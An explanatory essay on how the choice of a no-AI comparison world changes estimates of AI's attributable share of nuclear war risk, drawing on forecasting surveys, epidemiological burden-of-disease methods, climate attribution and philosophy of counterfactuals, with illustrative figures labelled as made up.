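# Choosing the no-AI baseline when estimating AI's share of nuclear war risk

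## What it means to say AI accounts for a share of nuclear war risk

The risk of nuclear war is the probability that somebody will use nuclear weapons, on a stated scale, before a stated date. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer noted in a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in artificial intelligence (AI) for military use. One way to express how much of the risk comes from AI is as a share, such as a tenth or half.

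AI's share of nuclear war risk depends on the alternative world used for comparison, so two people who accept the same forecast can calculate different shares. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both accept a 10% chance of nuclear war by 2045 (all figures here are made up). Ruth compares that future with one in which nobody builds AI beyond a capability level that she has to state. She puts the risk in that world at 6%, and concludes that AI accounts for 40% of the total. Daniel compares the same future with one in which AI develops just as fast but armed forces don't use it. He puts the risk there at 9%, and concludes that AI accounts for 10% of the total.

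Ruth and Daniel may agree on every fact about AI and war, but Ruth's number measures how much of the nuclear war risk depends on AI existing at all, while Daniel's measures how much depends on what armed forces do with it.

### The formula

Call the future as forecasters now see it, with AI developing and entering use as it probably will, the *expected world*. The *baseline* is the comparison world, in which AI is absent, slower or restricted in a stated way. *Excess risk* is the probability of nuclear war in the expected world minus the probability in the baseline, in percentage points. The *attributable share* is the excess risk divided by the expected-world probability, which simplifies to:

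share = 1 − (baseline probability ÷ expected probability)

With Ruth's numbers, the excess risk is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points and the share is 1 − (6 ÷ 10) = 40%. Both are worth reporting, because the share alone doesn't show how large the excess risk is. A 40% share is 4 percentage points if the total risk is 10%, but 0.04 points if the total risk is 0.1%.

AI's share reflects only the net difference between the total risk of nuclear war with AI and the total without it. A 40% share therefore does not mean that a historian could identify 40% of possible nuclear wars as "AI wars" afterwards. AI might play a visible part in a war that would have happened without it, and it might prevent some wars while causing others.

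The excess risk from AI can be negative. Suppose the probability of nuclear war is 6% in the expected world and 8% in a baseline without advanced AI, perhaps because early warning is worse there. The excess risk is then −2 percentage points, and AI's share is 1 − (8 ÷ 6), or about −33%, which means that nuclear war would be a third more likely without advanced AI.

Negative shares are hard to interpret because the scale is asymmetric. AI's share is 50% if it doubles the risk but −100% if it halves the risk. The share can't exceed 100%, because the baseline probability can't be less than zero, but it can fall far below −100%. When it's unclear whether AI raises or lowers the risk, it is safer to report the effect in percentage points.

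### AI as a risk factor

A direct risk is a possible catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without being one. AI may be both, but only its role as a risk factor counts toward its share of nuclear war risk.

Lists of dangers can easily miss AI's role in nuclear war risk. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which launched its report in October 2026, treats nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as separate threats, each with a "non-zero" risk of causing human extinction this century. If AI makes a nuclear exchange more likely, such a list counts the extra deaths under nuclear war and leaves the entry for AI unchanged.

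The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this kind of influence in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. The EA Forum's *existential risk factor* entry, which cites the book, defines the term as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. A security factor decreases that probability. Most nuclear wars would probably not be existential catastrophes, but the definition works equally well with "nuclear war" as the outcome.

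The word "increases" needs a comparison level. Ord's leading example is war between great powers, and its contribution is how far total existential risk would fall if there were no such war this century. Zero is a fairly clear level for great-power war but much less so for AI, where "none" might mean no machine learning at all, or nothing more capable than the systems of some particular year. Zero also isn't the only possible choice. For obesity, Anderson reports, the Lancet Commission estimated the health loss that policy could still prevent as the gap between the best and worst plausible futures in its models, rather than the gap between the forecast and a world without obesity.

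Shares for several risk factors also needn't add up to 100%. For example, a war might happen only if there is a crisis over Taiwan and an AI system has cut the time for decisions to a few minutes. Removing either factor would prevent the war, so each accounts for all of that war's probability. If AI's share is 40%, the other factors' shares can therefore add up to more than 60%.

### How AI could raise or lower the risk

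Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides what to do and orders a launch. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect it by, for example, putting missiles on submarines that are hard to find. When a warning is ambiguous, a government that is sure of its second strike can wait, while one that isn't may feel it has to launch early. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard scholar Bunn (2026) lists fear of losing vulnerable forces as one of the motives for using nuclear weapons first.

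AI could raise the risk in at least five ways:

- Faster decisions: AI-enabled systems may shorten the time that leaders have, or think they have, to check a warning before acting on it.
- Threats to second-strike forces: better sensing and autonomous weapons may make hidden missiles easier to find and destroy.
- Cyberattack: an AI-assisted attack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces may look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent.
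- False information: fabricated or mistaken reports may reach leaders in the middle of a crisis, when they have least time to sort them.
- Fear of a rival's lead: a state may strike before an opponent's AI gives that opponent a decisive advantage.

It could also lower the risk:

- Better warning: more accurate detection may mean fewer false alarms.
- Verification: automated analysis of imagery and sensor data may make cheating on arms agreements harder to hide.
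- Crisis advice: leaders may get a clearer picture of their options and of how an opponent is likely to respond.

Much of this can happen without AI in command and control. The SIPRI paper focuses on non-nuclear military uses because conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, aircraft and communications. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI can amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

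These effects may largely cancel out. If AI adds three percentage points of risk through shorter decision times and removes three through better warning, its share is zero, even though it has changed which wars are likely and why. A share near zero is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't matter.

### How large the total is

No one can observe the probability of nuclear war, so the available estimates of the total risk are judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) discussed their answers in teams and tried to persuade one another.

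In 2024 the institute and the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk, surveyed specialists in more depth. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

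| Event | End date | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 2030 | 4.5% | 4% | 2022 tournament |
| More than 10 million deaths within five years | 2045 | 5% | 1% | 2024 survey |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 2022 tournament |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | 3.4% | 1.83% | 2022 tournament |
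| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2022 tournament |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2022 tournament |

The tournament's expert figures come from its nuclear specialists. Only 13 answered the catastrophe and extinction questions, and only four answered the question about 1,000 deaths.

The forecasts behind these medians also varied widely. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. Even if every expert agreed that AI's share was 40%, the excess risk would still range from 0.4 percentage points at the bottom of the experts' middle range to 7.4 at the top.

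Nuclear war risk is hard to estimate partly because there is no usable track record. Some tournament forecasters started from a base rate of zero, since no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team said such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later brought forecasters and subject experts together in three workshops, partly to find out how far they disagreed about nuclear use and escalation.

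Newer surveys measure how many respondents expect nuclear use, not how probable they think it is. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. In it, 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. The other 78% expected no use, up from 52% a year earlier. If all 447 thought the chance was 30%, they could all reasonably have answered that it wouldn't happen. Anderson reports that the Lancet Commission went back to the 2022 tournament for the odds of human extinction in its 2026 report.

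The age of these forecasts matters because the expected world changes with the news. In *The Precipice*, Ord described war between great powers in the 2020s as almost unthinkable. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he wrote that the invasion had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to war. Expectations about AI have changed too, and the 2022 and 2024 surveys reflect what their participants expected at the time. The tournament's forecasters listed the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among their open uncertainties. Each total in the table therefore includes some guess about AI, but readers can't tell from the median what that guess was.

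### Fixing the event and the end date

"Nuclear war" is too loose a term to use in the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided it in the tournament so that the questions would also cover terrorist use. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* page, which announces a talk on the 2024 survey, uses "large-scale nuclear war" to mean one that causes at least 10 million deaths. Most people would call the use of a single nuclear weapon against a military base nuclear war, but it would kill far fewer people than that.

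The choice of event changes AI's share of the risk as well as the total risk. Suppose AI's main effect is to cause false alarms that end in one mistaken launch and then a ceasefire. The probability of nuclear use that kills more than 1,000 people might be 10% in the expected world and 7% in the baseline, which makes AI's share 30%. For more than 10 million deaths, the probabilities might be 2% and 1.9%, a share of 5%. If AI instead made it feasible to destroy an opponent's whole arsenal in one strike, its share could be higher for wars that kill more than 10 million people.

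Both probabilities also have to come from the same people answering the same question. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022 put the probability that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050 at 1.83%. Those surveyed in 2024 put the probability that 10 million people would die by 2045 at 1%, even though that event is far less extreme and the deadline is only five years earlier. Using the 2022 figure as the baseline and the 2024 figure as the expected-world risk would give a share of −83% for reasons unrelated to AI.

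The end date matters because small annual risks accumulate, a point that Bunn makes with a yearly chance of one in a thousand. Take that as the baseline in every year from 2027. In the expected world, let the risk be the same until the end of 2035 and then rise to three in a thousand because of AI. The probability of at least one war by each date is then:

| End of | Expected world | Baseline | AI's share |
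|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0% |
| 2045 | 3.83% | 1.88% | 51% |
| 2100 | 18.48% | 7.14% | 61% |

The rows differ only in the date at which the counting stops. As that date moves later, AI's share eventually stops rising and falls, because over a long enough period even the baseline world would probably have a nuclear war. On the same assumptions, AI's share is back down to about a third if the counting stops in the year 3000.

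## Specifying the comparison world before estimating

Anyone estimating AI's share of nuclear war risk should first write down the decision the estimate will inform. A defence ministry may be deciding whether to let AI interpret its early-warning data, while a foundation may be dividing its grants between work on AI and work on arms control. The ministry needs a baseline in which its own warning system doesn't use AI and almost everything else goes as forecast. That baseline would be of little use to the foundation, because it would still include most of the ways AI could affect nuclear war.

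A baseline can be chosen to suit a purpose, as in this example from public health. *Burden of disease attributable to unsafe drinking water, sanitation, and hygiene* compares present conditions with levels that match the indicators for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as closely as the data allow. Its results are therefore relevant to targets that governments have already accepted.

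The next step is to describe the baseline in enough detail that two estimators would imagine the same world. In *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024) list ten main steps for estimating how a pollutant or a policy affects health, including describing the situations to compare. They add that researchers don't always state the comparison when they calculate an attributable fraction, the health equivalent of AI's attributable share. One possible reason is that the field was using these fractions before it began to think about causes in terms of alternative worlds. Epidemiologists have since argued a good deal about which alternative to use, and much of that argument also applies to AI.

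### Four levels of minimum risk

In a 1999 paper on comparing health risks, Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez distinguished four comparison levels for a harmful exposure. Smoking shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that 20% of adults in some country smoke, and that smokers are ten times as likely as non-smokers to get a certain lung disease (the figures are made up). If a non-smoker's risk is 1, the average risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. In a country where nobody smokes it is 1, so smoking accounts for 1 − (1 ÷ 2.8), or 64%, of the disease. The other three levels leave some people smoking, and the share shrinks accordingly:

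| Comparison level | Meaning | Smokers in the baseline | Smoking's share of the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | The exposure with the lowest risk, attainable or not | 0% | 64% |
| Plausible minimum | A level one can imagine a society reaching, even if it is unlikely soon | 5% | 48% |
| Feasible minimum | A level that some population has already reached | 10% | 32% |
| Cost-effective minimum | The level that would result from measures worth their cost | 15% | 16% |

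Cigarettes are equally harmful in all four rows. Only the comparison differs.

For AI and nuclear war, the theoretical minimum would be whatever amount and use of AI makes nuclear war least likely. A plausible minimum might be a world where all nuclear-armed states keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A cost-effective minimum would include only those restrictions that reduce the risk enough to justify what states give up. The feasible minimum is harder to apply because it relies on observed examples. Epidemiologists can study a country with few smokers, but there is no other world with less AI to study, so the feasible minimum works only for things that vary between states. One could ask what would happen if every nuclear-armed state restricted military AI as tightly as the most cautious of them does now.

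Researchers sometimes have to use several levels in one study because of the evidence available. In *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene*, Prüss-Ustün, Wolf and colleagues (2019) used a plausible minimum for diarrhoea, in which everyone filters or boils their water, washes their hands with soap after contact with faeces, and lives where more than 75% of people have basic sanitation. For schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease caught from fresh water, the available studies supported only a feasible minimum of basic water and sanitation services. For trachoma, an eye infection, they used the theoretical minimum and assumed that good water, sanitation and hygiene would prevent every case.

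Combining all the diseases gives a total of 1.6 million deaths in 2016, which is hard to interpret because part of it is measured against an ideal world and part against a world with basic services. An estimator who adds up AI's effects on early warning, cyberattack and missile defence could easily mix baselines in the same way, using a strict baseline for one effect and a loose baseline for another.

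### Attributable and avoidable burden

Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016), in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, define attributable burden as the part of today's deaths and lost years of healthy life that would not have occurred if past exposure had been different. Avoidable burden is the part of the future burden that changing exposure now could prevent.

The attributable and avoidable burdens are similar for an exposure that kills quickly. The World Health Organization's *World Health Report 2002* explains that they can differ widely for tobacco because years pass between smoking and illness. If everyone gave up smoking tomorrow, many former smokers would still fall ill over the next decade. Those cases are part of the burden attributable to smoking, but not all of them can now be avoided.

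Avoidable burden is also smaller in practice because researchers usually calculate it for a partial change. Ogbo, Page and colleagues (2018), in *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, studied why most Nigerian mothers give babies under six months something besides breast milk. Four risk factors (little schooling, few or no antenatal visits, birth at home, and birth without a health professional) accounted for 52.8% of cases when compared with a population that had none of them. The researchers then estimated that changes of a size seen in earlier programmes and trends might prevent 10.5% of cases (confidence interval −5.4% to 24.7%), so the data were compatible with no benefit.

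Little or no schooling accounted for 22.8% of cases, but the avoidable part was only 0.5%, because the achievable scenario lowered the proportion of mothers in the lowest education group from 23% to 22%. Both calculations used the same surveys and relative risks, so the gap comes from how far the exposure falls in each baseline, not from delays between cause and effect.

Nuclear war risk lies wholly in the future, so the distinction between attributable and avoidable risk works a little differently for AI. An estimate of the attributable share can use a baseline that departs from real history years ago, such as a world in which neural networks never worked well. Avoidable risk is the part of the future risk that an achievable change starting now would remove, so its baseline has to start from the present. Published methods, existing chips and trained engineers will still be there the day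 after any new law or treaty. If AI raises the risk of nuclear war, the avoidable part of that risk is therefore likely to be smaller than the excess risk relative to a world in which nobody developed AI.

### Why public health chose the theoretical minimum

Murray and Lopez recommended the plausible minimum in 1999. The Global Burden of Disease Study, the largest continuing effort to measure what harms health, uses the theoretical minimum instead, and both men have co-written studies that use it. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, from the study's 2023 round, still does.

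The main reason to set every baseline by the same rule is that the risks can then be compared and ranked. In *Comparative Quantification of Mortality and Burden of Disease Attributable to Selected Risk Factors*, Ezzati, Vander Hoorn and colleagues complain that earlier researchers had measured each risk against its own arbitrary level. Studies of occupational injury, for example, counted every injury at work and so implicitly compared the present with a world in which nobody works. The World Health Organization likewise used the same theoretical minimum for every population group, to avoid what it called "shifting goal posts".

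Ezzati and colleagues also separate the size of a problem from the means of solving it. Measuring against the theoretical minimum counts the harm from a risk even when no remedy exists. If researchers counted only the harm that existing measures can remove, a deadly risk without a remedy would look unimportant, and nobody would have much reason to look for one.

The theoretical minimum can, however, make a problem look more tractable than it is, as the example of Nigerian mothers' schooling shows. A minister who reads that a risk factor causes half of all cases may expect a programme to prevent half of them. The World Health Organization accepted this point, noting in its report that the effect of partly removing an exposure is often more relevant to policy. It published estimates of avoidable burden for a range of partial reductions alongside the attributable figures.

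An estimate that uses the theoretical minimum still involves judgement. Forouzanfar and colleagues report that critics of the study's 2013 round disputed the ideal levels for blood pressure, cholesterol, sodium and air pollution. But the plausible minimum is probably more open to dispute, because people differ about what they can imagine and change their minds as events unfold.

How much of this applies to AI depends on the estimator's purpose. An estimator who ranks AI against other risk factors for nuclear war, such as the collapse of arms control or a crisis over Taiwan, has the same reason as the health researchers to use one rule for every factor. But if the estimate is meant to inform a single decision about AI, the estimator doesn't need to compare risk factors and can choose the baseline that fits the decision.

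### When the safest level isn't zero

The theoretical minimum is the level of exposure with the lowest risk, and that level need not be zero. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* (Rodgers, Ezzati and colleagues, 2004) used zero for smoking. Nobody can live without cholesterol, so for that it used the lowest levels found in earlier studies. For fruit and vegetables, which protect health, it used a high level of consumption, based on countries such as Greece.

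Alcohol is the contested case because drinking causes injuries and several diseases, but small amounts may lower the risk of others, including heart disease. In 2002, the World Health Organization used zero drinking as the baseline for everyone, but acknowledged that it might not be the safest level for every group. *Alcohol use and burden for 195 countries and territories, 1990–2016* argues that researchers should estimate the least harmful level from the evidence rather than assume it.

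For the 2020 round of the Global Burden of Disease Study, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which coordinates the study, estimated the lowest-risk amount of alcohol separately for each region, age group, sex and year. According to IHME's *High alcohol use*, the researchers weighted the curve relating drinking to each disease by that disease's share of all health loss in the group, then found the amount of alcohol at which the combined curve is lowest. Where heart disease is common, its curve counts for more and can move the minimum to a higher amount of alcohol.

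According to *Population-level risks of alcohol consumption by amount, geography, age, sex, and year*, the safest amount of alcohol in 2020 ranged from 0 to about 0.6 standard drinks a day for people aged 15 to 39, and from about 0.1 to 1.9 for those aged 40 and over. IHME also renamed the risk factor from "alcohol use" to "high alcohol use", meaning consumption above the safest level.

AI may resemble alcohol more than tobacco, since some of its uses could raise the risk of nuclear war and others could lower it. The least risky world might then be one in which states use AI for little besides checking warnings and verifying agreements. A world with no AI would be somewhat more dangerous than that, so AI's share of the risk would be lower if that world were the baseline. If the risk were 10% in the expected world, 8% without AI and 6% with only the protective uses, AI's share would be 20%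 against the no-AI baseline and 40% against the protective-use baseline.

The least risky level of AI use could also vary between states, as the least risky level of drinking does between groups of people. A country with few satellites and ageing radars might gain more from AI that interprets weak signals than a country with several independent warning systems. Researchers have measured how risk changes with alcohol consumption, but nobody has done this for AI use and nuclear war, so the least risky level is a matter of judgement.

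A baseline of "AI with only its good uses" also rules out a negative share for AI in advance, because by definition no world has a lower risk than this theoretical minimum. Finding out whether AI raises or lowers the risk on balance requires a baseline that removes the good uses along with the bad.

### How the AI disappears

Even when people agree on a level of exposure, the baseline can be unclear. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected to studies that attribute the difference in deaths between obese and thinner people to obesity. They argued that "no obesity" isn't a well-defined comparison until somebody says how the obesity goes away.

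A person can reach the same weight through exercise, a stricter diet, surgery or heavy smoking, and her chance of dying afterwards may depend on which. The question "how long would she live if she weighed 65 kilograms?" therefore has several answers. A study that compares people by weight may then fail to meet the condition epidemiologists call *consistency*, which requires each exposure level to correspond to one definite outcome for each person. Hernán and Taubman argued that this vagueness also makes it harder to find a fair comparison group, since the factors researchers must adjust for depend on why people weigh what they do.

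"No advanced AI" has the same difficulty in a more severe form. Here are three ways in which the world might reach 2045 without it:

- Research stalls because the known methods stop producing better systems.
- The United States, China and other powers agree to stop, and let inspectors into one another's data centres.
- A war over Taiwan destroys the factories that make most advanced chips.

All three worlds have equally little AI, but their nuclear war risks could differ greatly. In the second, rivals trust each other unusually well, which would probably make nuclear war less likely whatever happened to AI. The third begins with a war that could itself turn nuclear. An estimator who pictures the treaty will tend to give AI a larger share than one who pictures the chip war, and they may not notice why they disagree.

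Tyler VanderWeele replied to Hernán and Taubman in 2009 that different routes to the same exposure don't matter if they all lead to the same outcome. In 2013, VanderWeele and Hernán showed that when the routes do matter, an effect can still be interpreted as an average over them, weighted by how often each occurs. This suggests that we can estimate AI's share without choosing a single story, by listing the routes to a world without AI, giving each a weight and averaging the probabilities of nuclear war. The weights would then be part of the baseline, so whoever makes the estimate should publish them.

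Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, rejected the objection more fundamentally. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018), he argued that obesity affects health whether or not anyone can name a treatment that removes it. A causal model, an explicit account of which variables influence which others, lets the analyst set one variable to a new value and work out what follows. Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce had worried in 2016 that strictly requiring well-defined interventions would stop epidemiologists from studying important causes. In practice, epidemiologists have largely sided with these critics, and Forouzanfar and colleagues listed high body-mass index among the ten largest contributors to lost health in 2015.

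Pearl's reply is persuasive as a point about meaning, but it gives limited help in estimating nuclear war risk. It relies on a model of what would stay the same without AI, and there is no accepted model of this for relations between nuclear-armed states. Hernán's *Does water kill?* (2016) offers a more practical rule. No description of an intervention is complete, so researchers should add detail until experts agree that the remaining vagueness wouldn't change the answer. For AI and nuclear war, the description has to include how the world comes to be without AI, but it can omit the name of the laboratory where progress stalls.

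### Climate attribution

Climate scientists use the same formula to calculate an attributable share, but they apparently have less trouble choosing the baseline. Their *fraction of attributable risk* compares the probability of an extreme event in the actual climate with its probability in a climate without human influence.

In *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (2004), Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen applied it to a summer whose heat killed tens of thousands of people. They defined the event as an average summer temperature above a threshold that Europe had passed in 2003 and in no other year since 1851. They used climate simulations to estimate how often such summers would occur with human influence and with only natural influences, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun. They concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled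 the risk, which means a fraction of at least one half.

Their baseline doesn't explain why people never burned coal, and it doesn't need to, because the temperature depends on what is in the air and not on the politics that put it there. In VanderWeele's terms, the different routes to a clean atmosphere lead to the same outcome. The wording of the baseline still matters. People also emit particles that cool the climate by reflecting sunlight, so a baseline without human greenhouse gases is cooler than one without any human influence, and the two give different fractions.

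People estimating AI's share of nuclear war risk can use the same formula and define the event just as exactly, but they can't use the simple baseline, because the reasons for AI's absence would also affect the chance of war.

### A specification list

Seven questions cover most of the ways two estimators might picture the comparison world differently. The table applies them to "a world without advanced AI", first as people usually describe it and then in a more precise version. Other precise versions would work equally well for other purposes.

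| Question | Vague baseline | Repaired baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What disappears? | "Advanced AI", which could mean chatbots, autonomous weapons or all machine learning | Every AI system that would score higher on a named set of tests than the best system in existence on 31 December 2026 |
| Who goes without it? | Unstated: perhaps companies, perhaps armed forces | Everyone, including governments and secret programmes |
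| From what date? | Unstated | 1 January 2027 |
| By what means? | Unstated: a treaty, a technical failure or a war | Known methods stop producing better systems, for technical reasons that nobody foresaw |
| What takes its place? | Nothing, by default | Existing AI stays in use, and governments and companies spend the money on whatever they would probably choose next |
| What stays fixed? | "Everything else" | Arsenals, alliances, leaders and disputes are the same on 1 January 2027, and can then develop differently |
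| Over what period? | Unstated | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2045, for the same nuclear event in both worlds |

The repaired baseline keeps today's AI, including any help or harm it already does to early warning, so the share covers only the effect of further progress. The baseline also assumes that research fails, which no government could order. A stall of this kind suits a question about how much of the risk depends on better AI. An official considering a treaty would need to rewrite the fourth row and include the treaty's effects on trust and suspicion between the powers.

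The "What takes its place?" row is the easiest to leave blank. Armed forces that can't have better AI will turn to substitutes, which may carry nuclear risks of their own.

The estimator also needs to define "fixed" carefully. Freezing relations between the great powers until 2045 excludes any effect that AI has on nuclear war through those relations, such as fear of a rival's lead. Fixing only the starting point and letting events run from there includes these effects.

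The last row rules out the common shortcut of using the nuclear war risk of some earlier period as the risk without AI. Rigaud and colleagues give the example of a new road, where comparing illness from air pollution today with illness ten years after the road opens would mix up the road's effect with changes in the vehicles people drive. The nuclear risk of the 2010s likewise differs from that of the 2030s for many reasons besides AI, including arsenal sizes and the state of arms control, so the probabilities with and without AI have to cover the same years.

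Two estimators can do a quick test of whether a specification is good enough before they give any probabilities. Each reads the list and writes a page describing the baseline world in 2035. If one page describes an arms race in space and the other a thaw between Washington and Beijing, the list may need another line. The difference is acceptable if both estimators think either outcome could develop from the same starting point and allow for both in their probabilities.

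## Comparing with a world without advanced AI

The broadest baseline is a world in which nobody has advanced AI, meaning AI above a capability level the estimator has stated. Subtracting the nuclear war risk in that world from the risk in the expected world gives advanced AI's total effect. This includes effects through military use and through changes in economic growth, diplomacy and how much rival governments fear one another.

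These indirect effects could matter more than the military ones, and they could either raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several. Rapid growth might ease scarcity, a source of conflict, and AI might help inspectors monitor arms control agreements. But if growth reaches one country before others, it shifts the balance of power, and analysts since Thucydides have regarded such shifts as a cause of war. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each enter a war expecting to win.

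AI could also affect the risk indirectly by speeding up technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of progress in under ten years, while people still think and decide at the old pace. They illustrate this by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A world without advanced AI doesn't have this acceleration, so using it as the baseline counts the acceleration's effect on the risk as part of AI's share. If the baseline only kept AI out of armed forces, it would have the same acceleration as the expected world, and most of that effect would cancel out in the subtraction.

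### Where to draw the line

"Without advanced AI" can mean at least three things. The strictest version removes all machine learning, meaning every system that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A milder version freezes AI at today's level. The third lets AI improve, but not enough to match human experts.

The expert line needs a definition, and published definitions differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse define it as outperforming at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Rendall and colleagues define it as doing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A system could meet the first, lower standard years before the second, so estimators who both say "no human-level AI" might leave quite different systems in the baseline.

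Here is how the line could change AI's share if the risk in the expected world is 10% (the figures are made up):

| What the baseline lacks | What it keeps | Baseline risk | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machine learning | Conventional software only | 7% | 30% |
| Anything better than today's AI | Current systems, including military ones | 7.5% | 25% |
| AI that matches human experts | Current systems and some further progress | 8.5% | 15% |

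The order of the last two rows assumes that AI hasn't yet reached expert level. Rendall and colleagues note that some researchers think it has. If those researchers are right, a world without expert-level AI has less AI than today's world.

Removing more AI from the baseline doesn't always increase AI's share of the risk. If current machine learning prevents more wars than it causes, perhaps by catching false alarms, a world without any of it might have a risk of 8% instead of 7%, and AI's share would drop to 20%.

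Freezing AI at today's level probably gives the easiest baseline to use, because anyone can look up what today's systems do. A world without machine learning would have to diverge from real history decades ago, or else banks, hospitals and armies would lose software they rely on in a single day, which would itself be a shock.

### Automation without AI

All three versions include a great deal of automation. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the "dead hand". By most accounts, the high command would switch it on in a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor for the light, tremors and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while other equipment checked whether the high command was still in contact. If there had been explosions and contact had been lost, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who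 could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter needed no machine learning. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions, though the officers in the bunker apparently still made the final decision.

Warning systems also made dangerous errors long before modern AI. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiles 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. In one of them, in 1960, an American radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack. In 1980 a faulty computer chip put non-existent Soviet missiles on American screens. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

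The incidents show that a world without advanced AI would still have some risk from automated warning systems, but not how much. Baum and colleagues declined to turn the incidents into probabilities because experts disagree about how close they came to war. One study they cite argues that many came quite close, and another argues that none has come close since 1945.

An estimator who attributes every possible computer error to AI will overestimate AI's share of the risk. If conventional warning software adds one percentage point of risk both with and without advanced AI, that point cancels out when the risk without advanced AI is subtracted from the risk with it.

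### Why the AI is missing

Suppose first that advanced AI is missing because further progress proves technically impossible. This assumption changes the rest of the world least, but it still has side effects. Governments wouldn't know at once that progress had ended, and each might suspect for years that a rival had secretly found a way forward, so some of the fear that AI causes would outlast the progress. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting better AI would also lose a lot of money, which might set off a recession.

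A ban is different because governments choose it. Its effect on nuclear risk would depend on whether they can check that others comply. Countries that let inspectors into their data centres might find it easier to agree on missile inspections too. Without inspections, a ban could start a new quarrel between nuclear powers, and a government that believed a rival was cheating might threaten to bomb the rival's data centres.

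A war that destroys chip factories could turn nuclear, and it would also cause a shortage of chips for cars, phones and radars. An earthquake could destroy the same factories without a war. In either case, the absence of advanced AI might be temporary, since existing chips would keep working and companies would try to rebuild.

With an expected-world risk of 10%, the made-up figures might look like this:

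| Why there is no advanced AI | Baseline risk | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Progress proves technically impossible | 8% | 20% |
| Ban with inspections | 6% | 40% |
| Ban without inspections | 9% | 10% |
| War destroys chip production | 14% | −40% |

The −40% in the last row reflects the danger of the war and has almost nothing to do with AI. Averaging over all the possible reasons for AI's absence would include some of that danger in the result. A forecast conditional on AI's absence has the same problem, because a war is one of the likelier explanations for that absence. Whoever makes the estimate needs a principle for deciding which reasons to allow.

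### Closest worlds and minimal rewrites

According to the philosopher David Lewis's well-known account in *Counterfactuals* (1973), "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when C happens in the worlds with A that are most similar to ours.

Kit Fine used nuclear war as an example in a 1975 objection to Lewis's account. Most people would accept that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which Nixon presses the button and a wire fails is surely more like ours than one in ruins. Lewis's account therefore seemed to imply that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been no holocaust.

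Lewis replied in 1979 by spelling out what he meant by similarity. The closest world matches ours exactly for as long as possible. A small "miracle" then occurs, such as a few neurons firing differently in Nixon's head, and events follow the laws of nature from there. Rough resemblance later on counts for little or nothing, so a world where the wire stays intact is closer to ours than one where it fails.

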